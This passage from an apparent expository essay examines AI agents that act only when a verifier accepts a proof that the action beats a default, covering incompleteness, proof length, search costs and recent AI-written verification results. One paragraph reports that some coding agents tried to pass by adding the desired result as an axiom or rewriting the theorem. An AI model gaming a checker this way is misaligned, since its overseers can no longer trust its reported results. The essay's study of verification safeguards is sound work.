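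This refutes the claim that humans can never prove what a machine can't. But the humans have an extra premise, that the system is safe. If the designers add that premise as an axiom, they get a new system, and Panigrahy and Sharan can build a new program that defeats it. A human would have the same problem with a program built around their own reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general. So Schmidhuber is right that humans have no general exemption from these limits, but a person outside the agent can sometimes prove what the agent can't. For example, someone who trusts the verifier can see that the contrary program it rejected was good, and could approve it by hand. Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to checks that consult a human.

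Schmidhuber's point that the machine needs to prove only which option is better helps when both options share the same unknowns. If the dam's default already relied on an RSA signature, a proposal to send the same signed order over a faster line might be easy to prove better, because both options would carry the same risk of forgery. If the default is to send a technician in a van, that risk doesn't cancel, because only the proposal relies on a signature. The reply also doesn't avoid incompleteness, since Theorem 1 is itself about comparisons and its check never has to calculate a score.

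His best reply is that a machine with a finite life deals with a limited number of events, so theorems about infinite domains are mostly irrelevant to it. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a suggester needs a proof only about the action it is proposing. Theorem 3 and the argument about estimates both support him. If everything that affects utility happens within a known time and the axioms specify the probabilities, every good action usually has a proof, except possibly when actions tie.

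But a finite life doesn't make every proof easy to find. In a time-limited version of their theorem, Panigrahy and Sharan construct, for any number of steps *T*, a program that doesn't halt within *T* steps. Anyone who assumes that the system is safe can give a short proof of this, but the system has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost *T* steps. Schmidhuber's reply also doesn't cover an agent whose utility depends on what happens long after it has stopped running, such as whether a waste store ever leaks.

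### How much the missing proofs matter

We can't tell how common or valuable the missed improvements are from the fact that there are infinitely many. There would be infinitely many whether one improvement in a million had no proof or only one in a million had one. A single missed idea can also account for infinitely many missed programs, because we can take one improvement that has no proof and keep adding lines of code that do nothing. The theory can prove that all of these programs behave identically, so if any of them had a proof, the original would too.

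The contrary program outputs 1 after being rejected, but a program that simply outputs 1 is just as good and has a proof of a line or two. The agent therefore loses nothing by rejecting the contrary program if the suggester proposes the simple one instead. In Theorem 2, the searcher can't make this substitution because it must choose from a list that omits the simple program. A suggester that is free to invent its own actions has no such restriction. Moser and colleagues describe their theorems as worst-case results that don't rule out self-improvement, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

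So the loss depends on whether a provable substitute is nearly as good, and in the dam example one may be. The technician could make a single trip to deliver a secret list of random 20-digit codes, one for each future order. An attacker who knows nothing about the list has a 1 in 10^20 chance of guessing the next code, and proving this takes no assumption about factoring. But the list has to reach the dam safely first. RSA also works between strangers who have never shared a secret, and no known method of doing that has been proved secure.

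## What does it cost to find the proofs?

Many good actions have a proof, but the agent can't use it until the suggester has found it, written it out and had it checked. These three jobs can take vastly different amounts of work. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 isn't prime by writing on a blackboard that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The proof takes one line, and a patient person can check it by hand in a few minutes. According to a well-known story, finding it took Cole "three years of Sundays".

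The time needed to check a proof grows roughly in line with its length. The fastest check of the Riemann hypothesis proof processed about 19 gigabytes a minute, so a verifier with similar hardware can check a very long proof quickly. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject the result and force the model to try again. But each retry takes time, and an agent with a deadline may not have much.

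### How long the shortest proof can be

For a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic, no program can calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof that holds for every theorem. If one could, you could find out whether any statement is a theorem by checking every possible proof up to the limit, and no method can do that for such a theory.

Gödel's methods let us write down an example. Let G be the statement "G has no proof of fewer than 10^100 symbols".

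1. Suppose G did have a proof that short. Then G would be false, and the theory could prove it false by examining that very proof. The theory would prove both G and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.
2. If the theory is consistent, then, G has no proof that short, which means that G is true.
3. G still has a proof. There are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10^100 symbols, and a proof can go through them one by one, confirming that none of them proves G.

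The shortest proof of G therefore has at least 10^100 symbols, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If we add an axiom stating that the original theory is consistent, Steps 1 and 2 become a short proof of G in the new theory.

Gödel announced a general result of this kind, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorems of arithmetic have a proof of length *n* in a stronger theory that also covers sets of numbers, but no proof shorter than *f*(*n*) in arithmetic itself. In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed that adding any single axiom that arithmetic can't prove has a similar effect.

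G is contrived, but some ordinary mathematical statements behave the same way. Harvey Friedman found one about sequences of trees (branching diagrams) that is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. It has a short proof in a stronger theory, but its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has a length of at least 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on, in a tower of a thousand 2s.

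Even simple facts can need long proofs if the verifier uses a weak proof language. Suppose the weather station has 11 messages to send and 10 time slots, each with room for one message. Some message will have to wait, and a one-line counting argument proves it. But Armin Haken showed in 1985 that in resolution, a proof method behind many automatic solvers, the length of the proof grows exponentially with the number of slots. Two years later, Sam Buss showed that ordinary propositional logic has proofs of the same fact of manageable length.

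Designers therefore have a reason to give the verifier a strong theory such as ZFC, in which counting arguments are easy. The guarantee then depends on more axioms being true, though most mathematicians would accept those of ZFC.

### Proving that a proof exists

The theory can't prove G in any reasonable space, but it can quickly prove that G *has* a proof. If G is true, the long check in step 3 succeeds and provides a proof. If G is false, then by definition it has a proof of fewer than 10^100 symbols.

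Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes the problem this causes for a machine that may perform an action only after verifying a statement G. The machine might easily prove that G has a proof, and even write a program that would provably print it, but if the proof is astronomically long, the machine can't finish the calculation and so can't act. It also has no short way to infer G from "G has a proof", because a short proof of that step would give a short proof of G, and none exists.

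Weaver's remedy is to let the machine act on a proof that a statement is provable wherever it may act on a proof of the statement itself. For a suggester-verifier agent, this means accepting a proof of either the target theorem or the statement "the target theorem has a proof". This change needs no new assumption, because the agent's guarantee already assumes that the theory's theorems are true. If "the target theorem has a proof" is a theorem, then that proof exists, so the target theorem is also a theorem and therefore true.

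Weaver points out that the simple change doesn't solve every version of the problem. A machine might prove that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof, but still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Or it might prove "either A is true or A has a proof", which ought to be enough but fits neither accepted form. Weaver proposes a more general notion, "assertible", to cover such cases. A suggester-verifier agent usually needs to compare just two actions for one observation, so the simple change probably gives it most of the benefit, though the suggester must still find the short argument before the deadline.

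### Two search methods and their constants

If a usable proof exists, the obvious way to find it is to generate every possible proof in order of size. Schmidhuber notes that this takes time exponential in the size of the proof. His Gödel machine instead searches through *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. A short program can produce a long proof, for example by looping over a million similar cases.

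Each technique *w* gets a probability P(*w*), and shorter programs usually get higher probabilities. If programs are strings of bits, a program of length *l* can have probability 2^−l. The search runs in phases. In phase *i*, it runs each technique with P(*w*) ≥ 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(*w*) steps.

Suppose some technique *w* would take f(*k*) steps to prove a theorem of difficulty *k*. It succeeds in the first phase that gives it that many steps, so in that phase 2^i is less than 2f(*k*)/P(*w*). The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase *i* takes at most 2^i steps altogether, and all the phases up to and including it take less than twice that. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

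4 × f(k)/P(w) steps,

apart from some overhead for starting and stopping programs. Schmidhuber writes this as O(f(k)/P(w)), which is the same as O(f(k)) because 1/P(*w*) doesn't depend on the difficulty of the theorem. Nobody has to know in advance which technique is the fast one.

Computer scientists call this optimal, but the constant can make the method useless. A technique 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, has 1/P(*w*) = 2^100, or about 10^30. If it could find the proof in one second, the search might need more than 10^30 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Schmidhuber says that the constant slowdown factors in Leonid Levin's universal search, the basis of his method, are typically far above 10^1000.

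He replies that a Gödel machine can avoid the constant by rewriting its own proof searcher. But it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher, so the constant still applies to that search. He also describes a version that spends half its time on programs that build on a previously successful technique, which helps only after the machine has found one.

The formula explains why a trained suggester is so valuable, since training can raise P(*w*) for techniques that tend to work. If a model tries the right technique once in a thousand attempts, the factor falls from 10^30 to about 1,000. The factor may rise for a theorem unlike anything in the training data, because the model could assign the right technique a very low probability.

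The AI researcher Marcus Hutter developed another design with an optimality theorem and a huge constant. His AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment when it plans, and no computer can run it. AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle, limits the running time of the programs it considers to *t* and their length to *l*. Each program proposes an action and estimates the future reward it will earn.

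Before it acts, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a maximum length and keeps each program with a proof that its reward estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's world model. In each cycle, AIXItl runs every program it kept for up to *t* computation steps and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, it would always follow a program that reported an enormous estimate and did nothing.

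Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, as judged by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has such a proof. An excellent program whose estimate is provably too low can therefore lose to a mediocre one whose estimate is higher but not an overestimate.

AIXItl has to consider around 2^l programs, so each step takes time of about *t* × 2^l, which doubles with each extra bit of program length. For programs of up to 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the factor is about 10^301. The initial proof search also takes time exponential in the maximum proof length. Schmidhuber points out that this set-up time disappears in O() notation but still matters under a utility function that counts time. In his example, the environment gives a reward whenever the agent presses a lever, and a short proof could show that the agent should abandon its set-up and start pressing.

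Both theorems relate the computation used by a general search to that used by the best program it might find. They don't make it feasible to find a proof. A practical suggester has to do that by using knowledge about the specific problem.

### Strong play and proved play

Board games let us compare finding good actions directly with proving that they are good, because the rules are known exactly and people have worked on both. The checkers program Chinook, written by Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, won the world title in 1994 when the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six drawn games. Chinook defended the title against Don Lafferty in 1995 with one win and 31 draws. It chose its moves by searching ahead, estimating how good the resulting positions were, and looking up endgames in a database. Most of its opening moves had not been proved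 sound.

Schaeffer's team published that proof in 2007, 13 years after Chinook won the title. It showed that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The proof took about 10^14 calculations and relied on a database of 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces.

The proof needed to look at only a tiny fraction of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions in checkers. To show that a player can at least draw, we need one good move for that player in each position, but an answer to every reply the opponent could make. A program built only to play well can skip replies that look foolish.

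In Othello, the gap was twice as long. The program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to none in 1997, and in 2023 Hiroki Takizawa announced a proof that perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 10^28 possible positions.

Chinook's search was good enough to win the checkers title in 1994, but an agent that required proof that its opening moves were sound would have had to wait until 2007. The proof provided certainty, but it can't have added many wins, because Chinook already lost so few games.

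The games may make proofs look harder to find than they are for a suggester-verifier agent, which only has to prove that its move is at least as good as the default. Suppose the default move is a blunder that loses by force in six moves. A short search proves this, and therefore that every other move is at least as good. The suggester can pick among them with its usual estimates, so the agent keeps nearly all of its strength in that position. But in most openings the default is a reasonable move that probably draws. The suggester then has to prove that its own move also draws, or that the default is worse than it looks, and either proof can be as hard as solving a large part of the game.

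A long proof with many separate cases may take substantial work to check as well as to find. The checkers result, for example, came from a huge computation, and anyone who wants to verify it from scratch has to repeat much of that work.

### What proofs cost in 2026

For most of the history of software verification, people wrote the proofs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. With 220 working days in a year, that is about two lines of code per person per day, which is too slow for almost any agent to wait for a proof.

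AI has made such work much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned existing software tests into statements for Claude to prove. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That averages about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 test entry points counted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

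These proofs establish less than the seL4 proof does. They show that a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled machine. The program can still compute the wrong answer, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. The cost comparison is therefore only approximate, but most projects could not have produced even these limited proofs when experts had to write them by hand.

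Google DeepMind took on a more demanding specification in November 2026. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of untrusted proof for each trusted line.

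AI-written proofs are often very long. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts Georges Gonthier's landmark 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem at about 60,000 lines. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude turned a proof first published in 129 pages into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The extra length hardly matters if the verifier reads gigabytes a minute.

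The Fermat project mainly shows how much work it takes to formalise a proof, because mathematicians had already found one. Andrew Wiles had worked on the problem for about seven years. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes a smaller example of the same kind. Traytel asked Claude to formalise the main result of a recent paper in financial mathematics, a field he says he knows little about. The finished proof took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines. Traytel mostly encouraged Claude to keep going and occasionally suggested that it look for existing material.

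A suggester normally has no published argument to copy, so prices for finding new proofs are more relevant. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) measured these prices for CoCo-Prover, a system that decides which parts of a proof to work on and how much to spend on each. They gave it fixed programs and fixed statements to prove, with a limit of $30 per problem. The table shows how many problems it solved with each of three language models and, for the collections of small problems, the average cost per solved problem.

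| Problems | GPT-5.6-Terra | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (161 small programs) | 161, at $0.62 | 161, at $1.46 | 156, at $0.25 |
| VERINA (189 small programs) | 189, at $1.30 | 186, at $2.89 | 189, at $0.42 |
| AlgoVeri (77 algorithms) | 69, at $1.08 | 62, at $2.70 | 72, at $0.67 |
| Vero (43 tasks from whole code repositories) | 23 | 26 | 6 |

A proof about a small program now costs a few dollars, and often less. Proofs about larger programs are harder to find. On Vero, the best run left 17 of the 43 tasks unsolved, and ordinary coding agents using the same models solved at most three. Spending more doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues found that two of the systems they compared, both running on GPT-5.6-Terra, solved relatively few additional small problems after spending about $5 per problem. CoCo-Prover did better partly because it looked for intermediate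 results that it could prove once and reuse. Without that ability, its costs on a sample of 30 problems rose by 41.6%, and it solved 27 instead of all 30.

Some coding agents also tried to avoid the work by adding the desired result as an axiom or rewriting the theorem to make it easier. Yao and colleagues didn't count these as solutions. A suggester could do the same, so the verifier must reject both new axioms and altered theorems.

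### Who pays, and what happens at the deadline

The suggester uses most of the computation, because it makes every failed attempt while the verifier reads only one finished proof. A stronger suggester can therefore prove more without any change to the verifier. In the Vero results, changing the language model raised the number of solved tasks from 6 to 26. A stronger suggester can't shorten the shortest proof, though. If that proof is too long to write out, a stronger suggester helps only if it leads to a different action or, under Weaver's rule, to a short argument that the proof exists.

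The suggester must also divide its time between looking for a better action and looking for a proof. Taking time from the action search reduces optimization power only slightly, by the measure used earlier. Drawing half as many candidates loses 1 bit, and drawing a tenth as many loses 3.3 bits. If the suggester doesn't finish the proof, the agent takes the default and loses everything the search gained.

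Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a suggester could reach 20 bits by spending all its time on the action search. If it spends half its time on the proof, it reaches 19 bits and finishes the proof with 60% probability, for an average of 11.4 bits. If it spends nine-tenths of its time on the proof, it reaches only 16.7 bits but finishes with 80% probability, for an average of 13.3. The extra time on the proof more than makes up for the slightly less impressive action. Average bits are only a rough guide to value, but the reason for the result is general. An action search that stops early still has its best candidate so far, but the verifier won't accept an unfinished proof.

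A sensible suggester can reduce this problem by starting with a modest improvement that it can prove quickly, keeping that proof in reserve, and using the remaining time to look for something better. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent doesn't have time to work out the best route, but it should be easy to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home and going hungry. It can work out the route later. Limited changes like this are often easier to prove useful than complete new plans.

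The suggester also has to decide when to give up. Yao and colleagues give a solved problem a value of 1, minus a penalty for the computing used, and let the prover stop at any time for a value of 0. An agent with other uses for its computing time is sometimes right to stop early and take the default, but the suggester will sometimes stop just before it would have succeeded.

Much of the work can be done ahead of time. The weather station could prove facts about its relay network over the summer and use them when a storm arrives, just as CoCo-Prover reuses intermediate results. If the proof about the 200 relays is ready by autumn, the suggester has to show only that the network is in the condition the proof assumes. This works for situations that the designers or the suggester can foresee. In a new kind of emergency, the suggester has to start its proofs from scratch, often with very little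 time.

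## How much have proof-checked programs and plans given up in practice?

Programs and planning puzzles have exact rules, so researchers can count how many correct proposals an agent would lose by requiring proofs. Each proposal is either wrong, correct but unproved, or proved. The correct but unproved ones are the hardest to count, because a failed search for a proof doesn't show whether the proposal was wrong. Passing some tests helps, but settling the question takes a stronger prover, a counterexample or a person who works through the case by hand.

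### Plans that solve every instance

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), Stein, Jain and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to write programs that produce plans. In Spanner, one of the 13 planning domains, a man walks one way from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten every loose nut. Spanners lie along the route, and each works only once. The model writes a program that takes any valid layout and returns a list of actions. It also writes a Lean proof that, for every such layout, each action is possible when it is taken and the goal is met at the end.

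All 13 programs solved six small test problems, after at most one round of debugging. The model wrote proofs for 12 of the programs. For seven domains (Delivery, Ferry, Grippers, Heavy, Hiking, Logistics and Satellite), it wrote the whole proof and repaired it when Lean reported errors. For the other six, it replied that the proof was too complex to write in one go, so Stein and colleagues had it sketch the proof as a series of smaller lemmas and prove them separately. This worked for Blocksworld, Goldminer, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. For Transport, they report only that the model couldn't produce a proof.

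The Transport program is probably correct. It solved every problem in the easy and medium test sets from a 2023 planning competition, and people had already proved by hand that a program for the same domain always succeeds. Rovers was the only one of the 13 domains without such a hand proof, and the model proved the Rovers program correct in about 49 minutes. So the proof requirement seems to have excluded one correct program in 13.

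The test conditions were favourable, though. Stein and colleagues left out four domains from the earlier work. Language models struggle to find any general plan for one, it is hard to state which problems have a solution in two others, and the fourth nearly duplicated a domain they kept. For each domain they tested, they also gave the model a strategy, the conditions that define a valid problem, and facts that stay true throughout, such as that every nut is either tight or loose.

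An agent solving a single Transport problem wouldn't need the missing proof. These domains are deterministic, so a verifier can step through the proposed plan and confirm that it reaches the goal. If reaching the goal is all that matters, no fallback can do better than a confirmed plan. The unproved program is still good at suggesting plans, and the agent lacks only the assurance that the program will succeed on every problem.

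The theorem doesn't limit the length of a plan either. A program can satisfy it whether it delivers parcels one at a time or fills the truck first. The study therefore shows how often a correct program gets a proof, but not whether the best programs do.

### Faster code from an untrusted optimizer

Research on code optimization measures quality. An untrusted optimizer rewrites a program, and a checker tries to prove that the new version behaves like the original. If the proof fails, the original stays in use as the fallback.

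In *LLM-Vectorizer*, Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 149 loops to process eight numbers at a time instead of one, with up to 100 attempts per loop. For 24 loops, every attempt failed simple tests on random inputs. They then checked the rewrites of the other 125 loops with Alive2, a tool that uses an automatic solver to compare two versions of a program. Alive2 proved 57 rewrites equivalent to the original, showed that 37 were wrong, and reached no verdict on 31 because it ran out of time or memory or had no description of some instruction. The 57 proofs cover only a fixed number of passes through each loop.

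The study can't show how many of those 31 rewrites were correct. The proof requirement lost nothing if none were, and 31 of 88 correct rewrites (35%) if all were. Of the 94 rewrites that got a verdict, 61% were correct, and the same rate would suggest about 19 of the 31. But loops that the solver couldn't reach a verdict on may differ from the rest.

Taneja and colleagues report speedups of 1.1 to 9.4 times over leading compilers, but they timed only the proved loops, so we can't compare speeds before and after the filter. One of these loops updates the current entry of a list and then reads the next entry. GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler did not vectorize it because their built-in analysis couldn't rule out interference between one pass and the next. There was no interference, and GPT-4's version ran 2.09 times as fast as Intel's and 8.08 times as fast as GCC's. An ordinary compiler makes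 only the changes its own rules show to be safe, so it already loses some speed. An untrusted optimizer that searches freely and has its output checked afterwards can recover some of that speed.

Speeds measured without a proof filter are also hard to interpret, because some of the speed that a filter removes comes from incorrect programs. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relied on tests and reports that 96.0% of its model's programs passed, with an average speedup of 1.47 over GCC's highest standard optimization level. But 37 of the 125 loops that passed Taneja and colleagues' tests, or 30%, turned out to be wrong.

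In later work, *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to simplify code, rewarding it when the checker Alive2 proved the result equivalent to the original. On 4,386 functions, Alive2 proved 89.9% of the rewrites correct and reached no verdict on 1.5%. Nearly all the rest were wrong or weren't valid code. With the original code kept wherever a rewrite wasn't proved, the functions ran an estimated 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for the handwritten optimizer the model had learned from. If every undecided rewrite had been correct and had brought the average gain, the overall figure would have been about 2.33.

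That loss is very small, partly because Fang and colleagues kept only functions for which Alive2 had already proved the handwritten optimizer's output correct, which removed many of the hard cases. A high acceptance rate also doesn't show that a model is improving the code. Before training, 73.2% of the model's outputs passed Alive2, but most of these were exact copies of the input, and only 1.2% of functions became faster.

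Training with a checker may also make an optimizer more conservative. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a model learned to postpone computations until a program needs their results. It generally made either the same changes as Wyvern, an existing optimizer for that task, or fewer. On average, its programs took 97% longer to run than Wyvern's, although 9.8% ran faster. The study attributes the conservative behavior to the verification constraint, but a weak model could also explain part of the difference.

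### Writing the faster program and its proof together

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, tested something closer to a suggester that searches for an action and a proof together. They gave a coding agent 189 small Lean functions and asked for faster versions, each with a proof that it returns the same result on every valid input. The agent succeeded on 156. Counting failures as no change, the geometric mean speedup was 1.85 times, but the median was 1.12 times. A few very large gains account for much of the difference.

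One function finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list, the longest run of rising numbers you can get by deleting entries. The original tries both keeping and skipping each entry, so its work can double with every entry added. The agent's version fills in a table from the end of the list and ran more than 4,000 times as fast. To prove the two equivalent, the agent needed a lemma connecting each table lookup to the original calculation, for every remaining part of the list and every possible previous entry. The three largest speedups, of up to 128,292 times, came from replacing long sums with formulas, much as n(n + 1)/2 replaces adding up the numbers from 1 to n.

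The 33 failures can't be sorted into wrong programs and unproved ones. Some functions may have had no faster version, and for others the agent may have found one but failed to prove it. Ye and colleagues suggest matched runs with and without the proof requirement to measure how much it limits the agent, but they haven't done them. The original functions were also written to be correct first and fast second, which left plenty of room for improvement.

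They then tried whole applications. Few exist in Lean, so their system translated programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. The agent looked for functions to speed up in 17 of the translations and produced 92 proved rewrites with an average speedup of 1.86 times. The whole applications became only 1.12 times as fast, because much of their running time was in code the agent hadn't changed.

Translating the applications into Lean slowed them far more than the rewrites sped them up. On average, the Lean versions took about 7.6 times as long as the originals, and still took 6.8 times as long after optimization. A count of rejected proposals would not show this slowdown. An agent can lose a lot by moving its work into a language where proofs are practical, even if it then proves nearly everything it tries. The Alive2 studies avoided this slowdown by checking code in the form that an ordinary compiler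 uses.

### What a verified compiler leaves out

Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved in advance that the optimizations in CompCert, their C compiler, preserve what a program does, so most of the optimizations need no new proof for each program. In 2009, Leroy reported that on a small set of benchmarks, code compiled by CompCert ran more than twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC. It was 7% slower than GCC's code at the first optimization level and 12% slower at the second. These figures are old, but they suggest that a carefully designed compiler can give up little speed.

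CompCert performs standard simplifications, such as working out constants in advance and reusing repeated calculations. It doesn't vectorize loops or substantially reorganise them, as GCC can. CompCert's proofs usually match the new program to the old one step by step. A reorganised loop does the same work in a different order, so the two programs may not match again until the loop ends. For every program the compiler might receive, the proof must show that no step reads a value that another step has changed too early or too late.

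For some optimizations, CompCert's developers avoided having to prove that the search for a solution is correct. When the compiler decides which variables to keep in the processor's fastest storage, an unverified program proposes an assignment and a verified checker examines it. In 2020, Cyril Six, Sylvain Boulmé and David Monniaux used the same method to add an optimization that reorders instructions. Ye and colleagues point out that a fixed set of verified optimizations can find only the improvements those optimizations can express. CompCert's missing speed is therefore mostly due to proofs that nobody has written, and is little evidence of what is impossible to prove.

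### Which correct proposals go unproved?

Testing a system on proposals already known to be correct shows how many correct ones a proof requirement would reject. In *LLM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 74 correct code changes and 74 incorrect ones. Alive2 could give full guarantees for 30 of the correct changes, and it proved 20 of those within two hours each. Their own system, Trivet, which combines GPT-5.5 with Lean, proved all 74 correct changes and refuted 73 of the incorrect ones. Half of the 30 were included because Alive2 couldn't settle them in ten seconds, so Alive2 would probably fail on fewer than a third of ordinary cases.

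One of the changes that Alive2 failed to verify relies on the simple fact that if you divide a whole number x by y, round down and multiply by y again, the result is never more than x. For 32-bit numbers, Alive2 hadn't proved this after two hours, because its solver breaks the arithmetic down into operations on single bits. Trivet took 339 seconds, since a Lean proof can use ordinary algebra. But Alive2 proved the easy cases in under a second, while Trivet typically needed several minutes, so it makes sense for a verifier to accept proofs from either.

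Yao and colleagues also worked with programs that they had checked by hand or that the benchmarks' creators said were correct. On the AlgoVeri collection, a simple prover running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash proved 58.4% of these programs correct, while CoCo-Prover proved 93.5% using the same language model. The simple prover therefore failed on about a third of the programs only because of how it organised its search.

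| Proposals | Wrong | Not proved | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 vectorized loops (Taneja and colleagues) | 61 | 31, unclear how many correct | 57 |
| 4,386 simplified functions (Fang and colleagues) | 8.4% | 1.5%, unclear how many correct | 89.9% |
| 13 planning programs (Stein and colleagues) | none found | 1, probably correct | 12 |
| 30 correct code changes, Alive2 (Liao and colleagues) | 0 | 10, all correct | 20 |
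| The same 30, Trivet (Liao and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Stronger provers have nearly closed the gap for small, self-contained programs, but it remains wide for large programs, where a proof has to connect many definitions across many files. CoCo-Prover's best run left 17 repository tasks unsolved, all of which involved correct code. Planning has changed just as quickly. According to Stein and colleagues, earlier automatic proofs in planning had worked only in simple cases, such as clearing a single block or making deliveries with one vehicle.

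It is less clear whether the best proposals are among the proved ones. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the proposals with the largest gains did get proofs, because a formula that replaces a long sum brings an enormous speedup and also has a short mathematical explanation. This is evidence against the idea that the best proposals are always the hardest to prove.

In Taneja and colleagues' study, by contrast, some of the most valuable rewrites may have been among those for the 31 loops left without a verdict. The study's last method for helping Alive2 applied only to loops whose passes don't depend on one another, and all 31 failed a cautious test of that condition. Dependence between passes often stops GCC and Clang from vectorizing a loop, and several of GPT-4's big speedups came from loops of this kind.

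An optimizer can sometimes save such a rewrite by changing it slightly. Ye and colleagues describe a guarded version, which uses the fast code when the input meets a stated condition and the original code otherwise. The proof then has to cover only inputs that meet the condition. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (Kwon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds run-time checks when Alive2 can't prove a rewrite in advance. Its coverage of loops was 13.9% greater than the standard LLVM compiler's and 10.6% greater than GCC's. The checks in both methods take some running time, but they allow the optimizer to keep rewrites that would otherwise be discarded.

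### From programs to actions

These results probably overstate how often an agent acting in the world could prove that a good action is good. A code optimizer starts with a program that already gives the right answers and only has to prove that the new program gives the same ones. An agent deciding whether to open a dam's floodgates has no option already known to be right that it can match in this way, because its two options lead to different outcomes.

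The optimizers also proved only that their code's output was unchanged, not that the code was faster. They then measured or estimated the speed and discarded the versions that brought no gain. That works because a computer can run both versions thousands of times without consequences. The agent can't test opening the floodgates on the real valley before deciding, so it has to prove the benefit from its world model.

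Ye and colleagues also restricted their agent to functions that don't read files, use the network or otherwise interact with anything outside the program, because Lean doesn't define what those operations do. This restriction would exclude most of what an agent acting in the world does.

Proofs about software, like the agent's guarantee, depend on an accurate formal model. Ye and colleagues proved that each faster function matched the Lean translation, but they only tested whether the translation matched the original. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the 18,642 tests that the originals passed. If a translation is faulty, an optimized function proved to match it has the same fault. Faults in a world model are harder to find, because the world can't be run on thousands of test inputs as a program can.

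## What can be proved about an uncertain physical world?

A proof that opening a dam's floodgates is better than leaving them shut is a proof about a world model. The verifier can check that the conclusion follows from the model's axioms, but not whether the river behaves as they describe. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of a system's safety depends on the world, and therefore on a world model.

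Fallenstein and Soares raise this problem with their own design. It allows for uncertainty by giving the agent a probability distribution over possible environments, but they still call it unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment in formal logic. They think logic is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of the agent's future versions but a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment. Any description of a physical environment leaves something out, unlike source code, which specifies every step a program will take.

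### Writing uncertainty into the axioms

An agent can prove things about an uncertain world because axioms can describe probabilities. Schmidhuber gives his Gödel machine environment axioms, which define a set M of probability distributions that might govern the environment. The set can be broad enough to include every distribution a program could compute, or narrow enough to fix the whole future. Other axioms cover ordinary probability theory. In Schmidhuber's example of a theorem, if certain bits of the machine's memory and input have certain values, then for every distribution in M, a particular input has more than a 99.8% chance of appearing at some point in the next 15,597 steps. The proof is as certain as any in arithmetic, although the input may never appear.

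Past observations can also be used in a proof. Schmidhuber's machine has an instruction that turns the current contents of its memory, including its inputs, into a theorem. A suggester-verifier agent can treat a logbook as part of its observation *o*. For example, the reliability of the weather station's old telephone line could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Using the line was a good action, but this couldn't be proved, because the axioms allowed the line to be worse than the radio, which works at most 90% of the time. Suppose we add one axiom that makes every reliability in that range equally likely beforehand, and another that treats calls as independent tries. The line's expected reliability is then 0.75 before any calls. After 20 successes in 20 calls, Bayes' rule raises it to about 0.95, so the target theorem has a short proof.

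That proof is only as reliable as the two new axioms. If the operators made all 20 calls in fine weather and storms bring the line down, the warning won't get through in a storm, even though the theorem still follows from the axioms.

### Better on average, or better in every model

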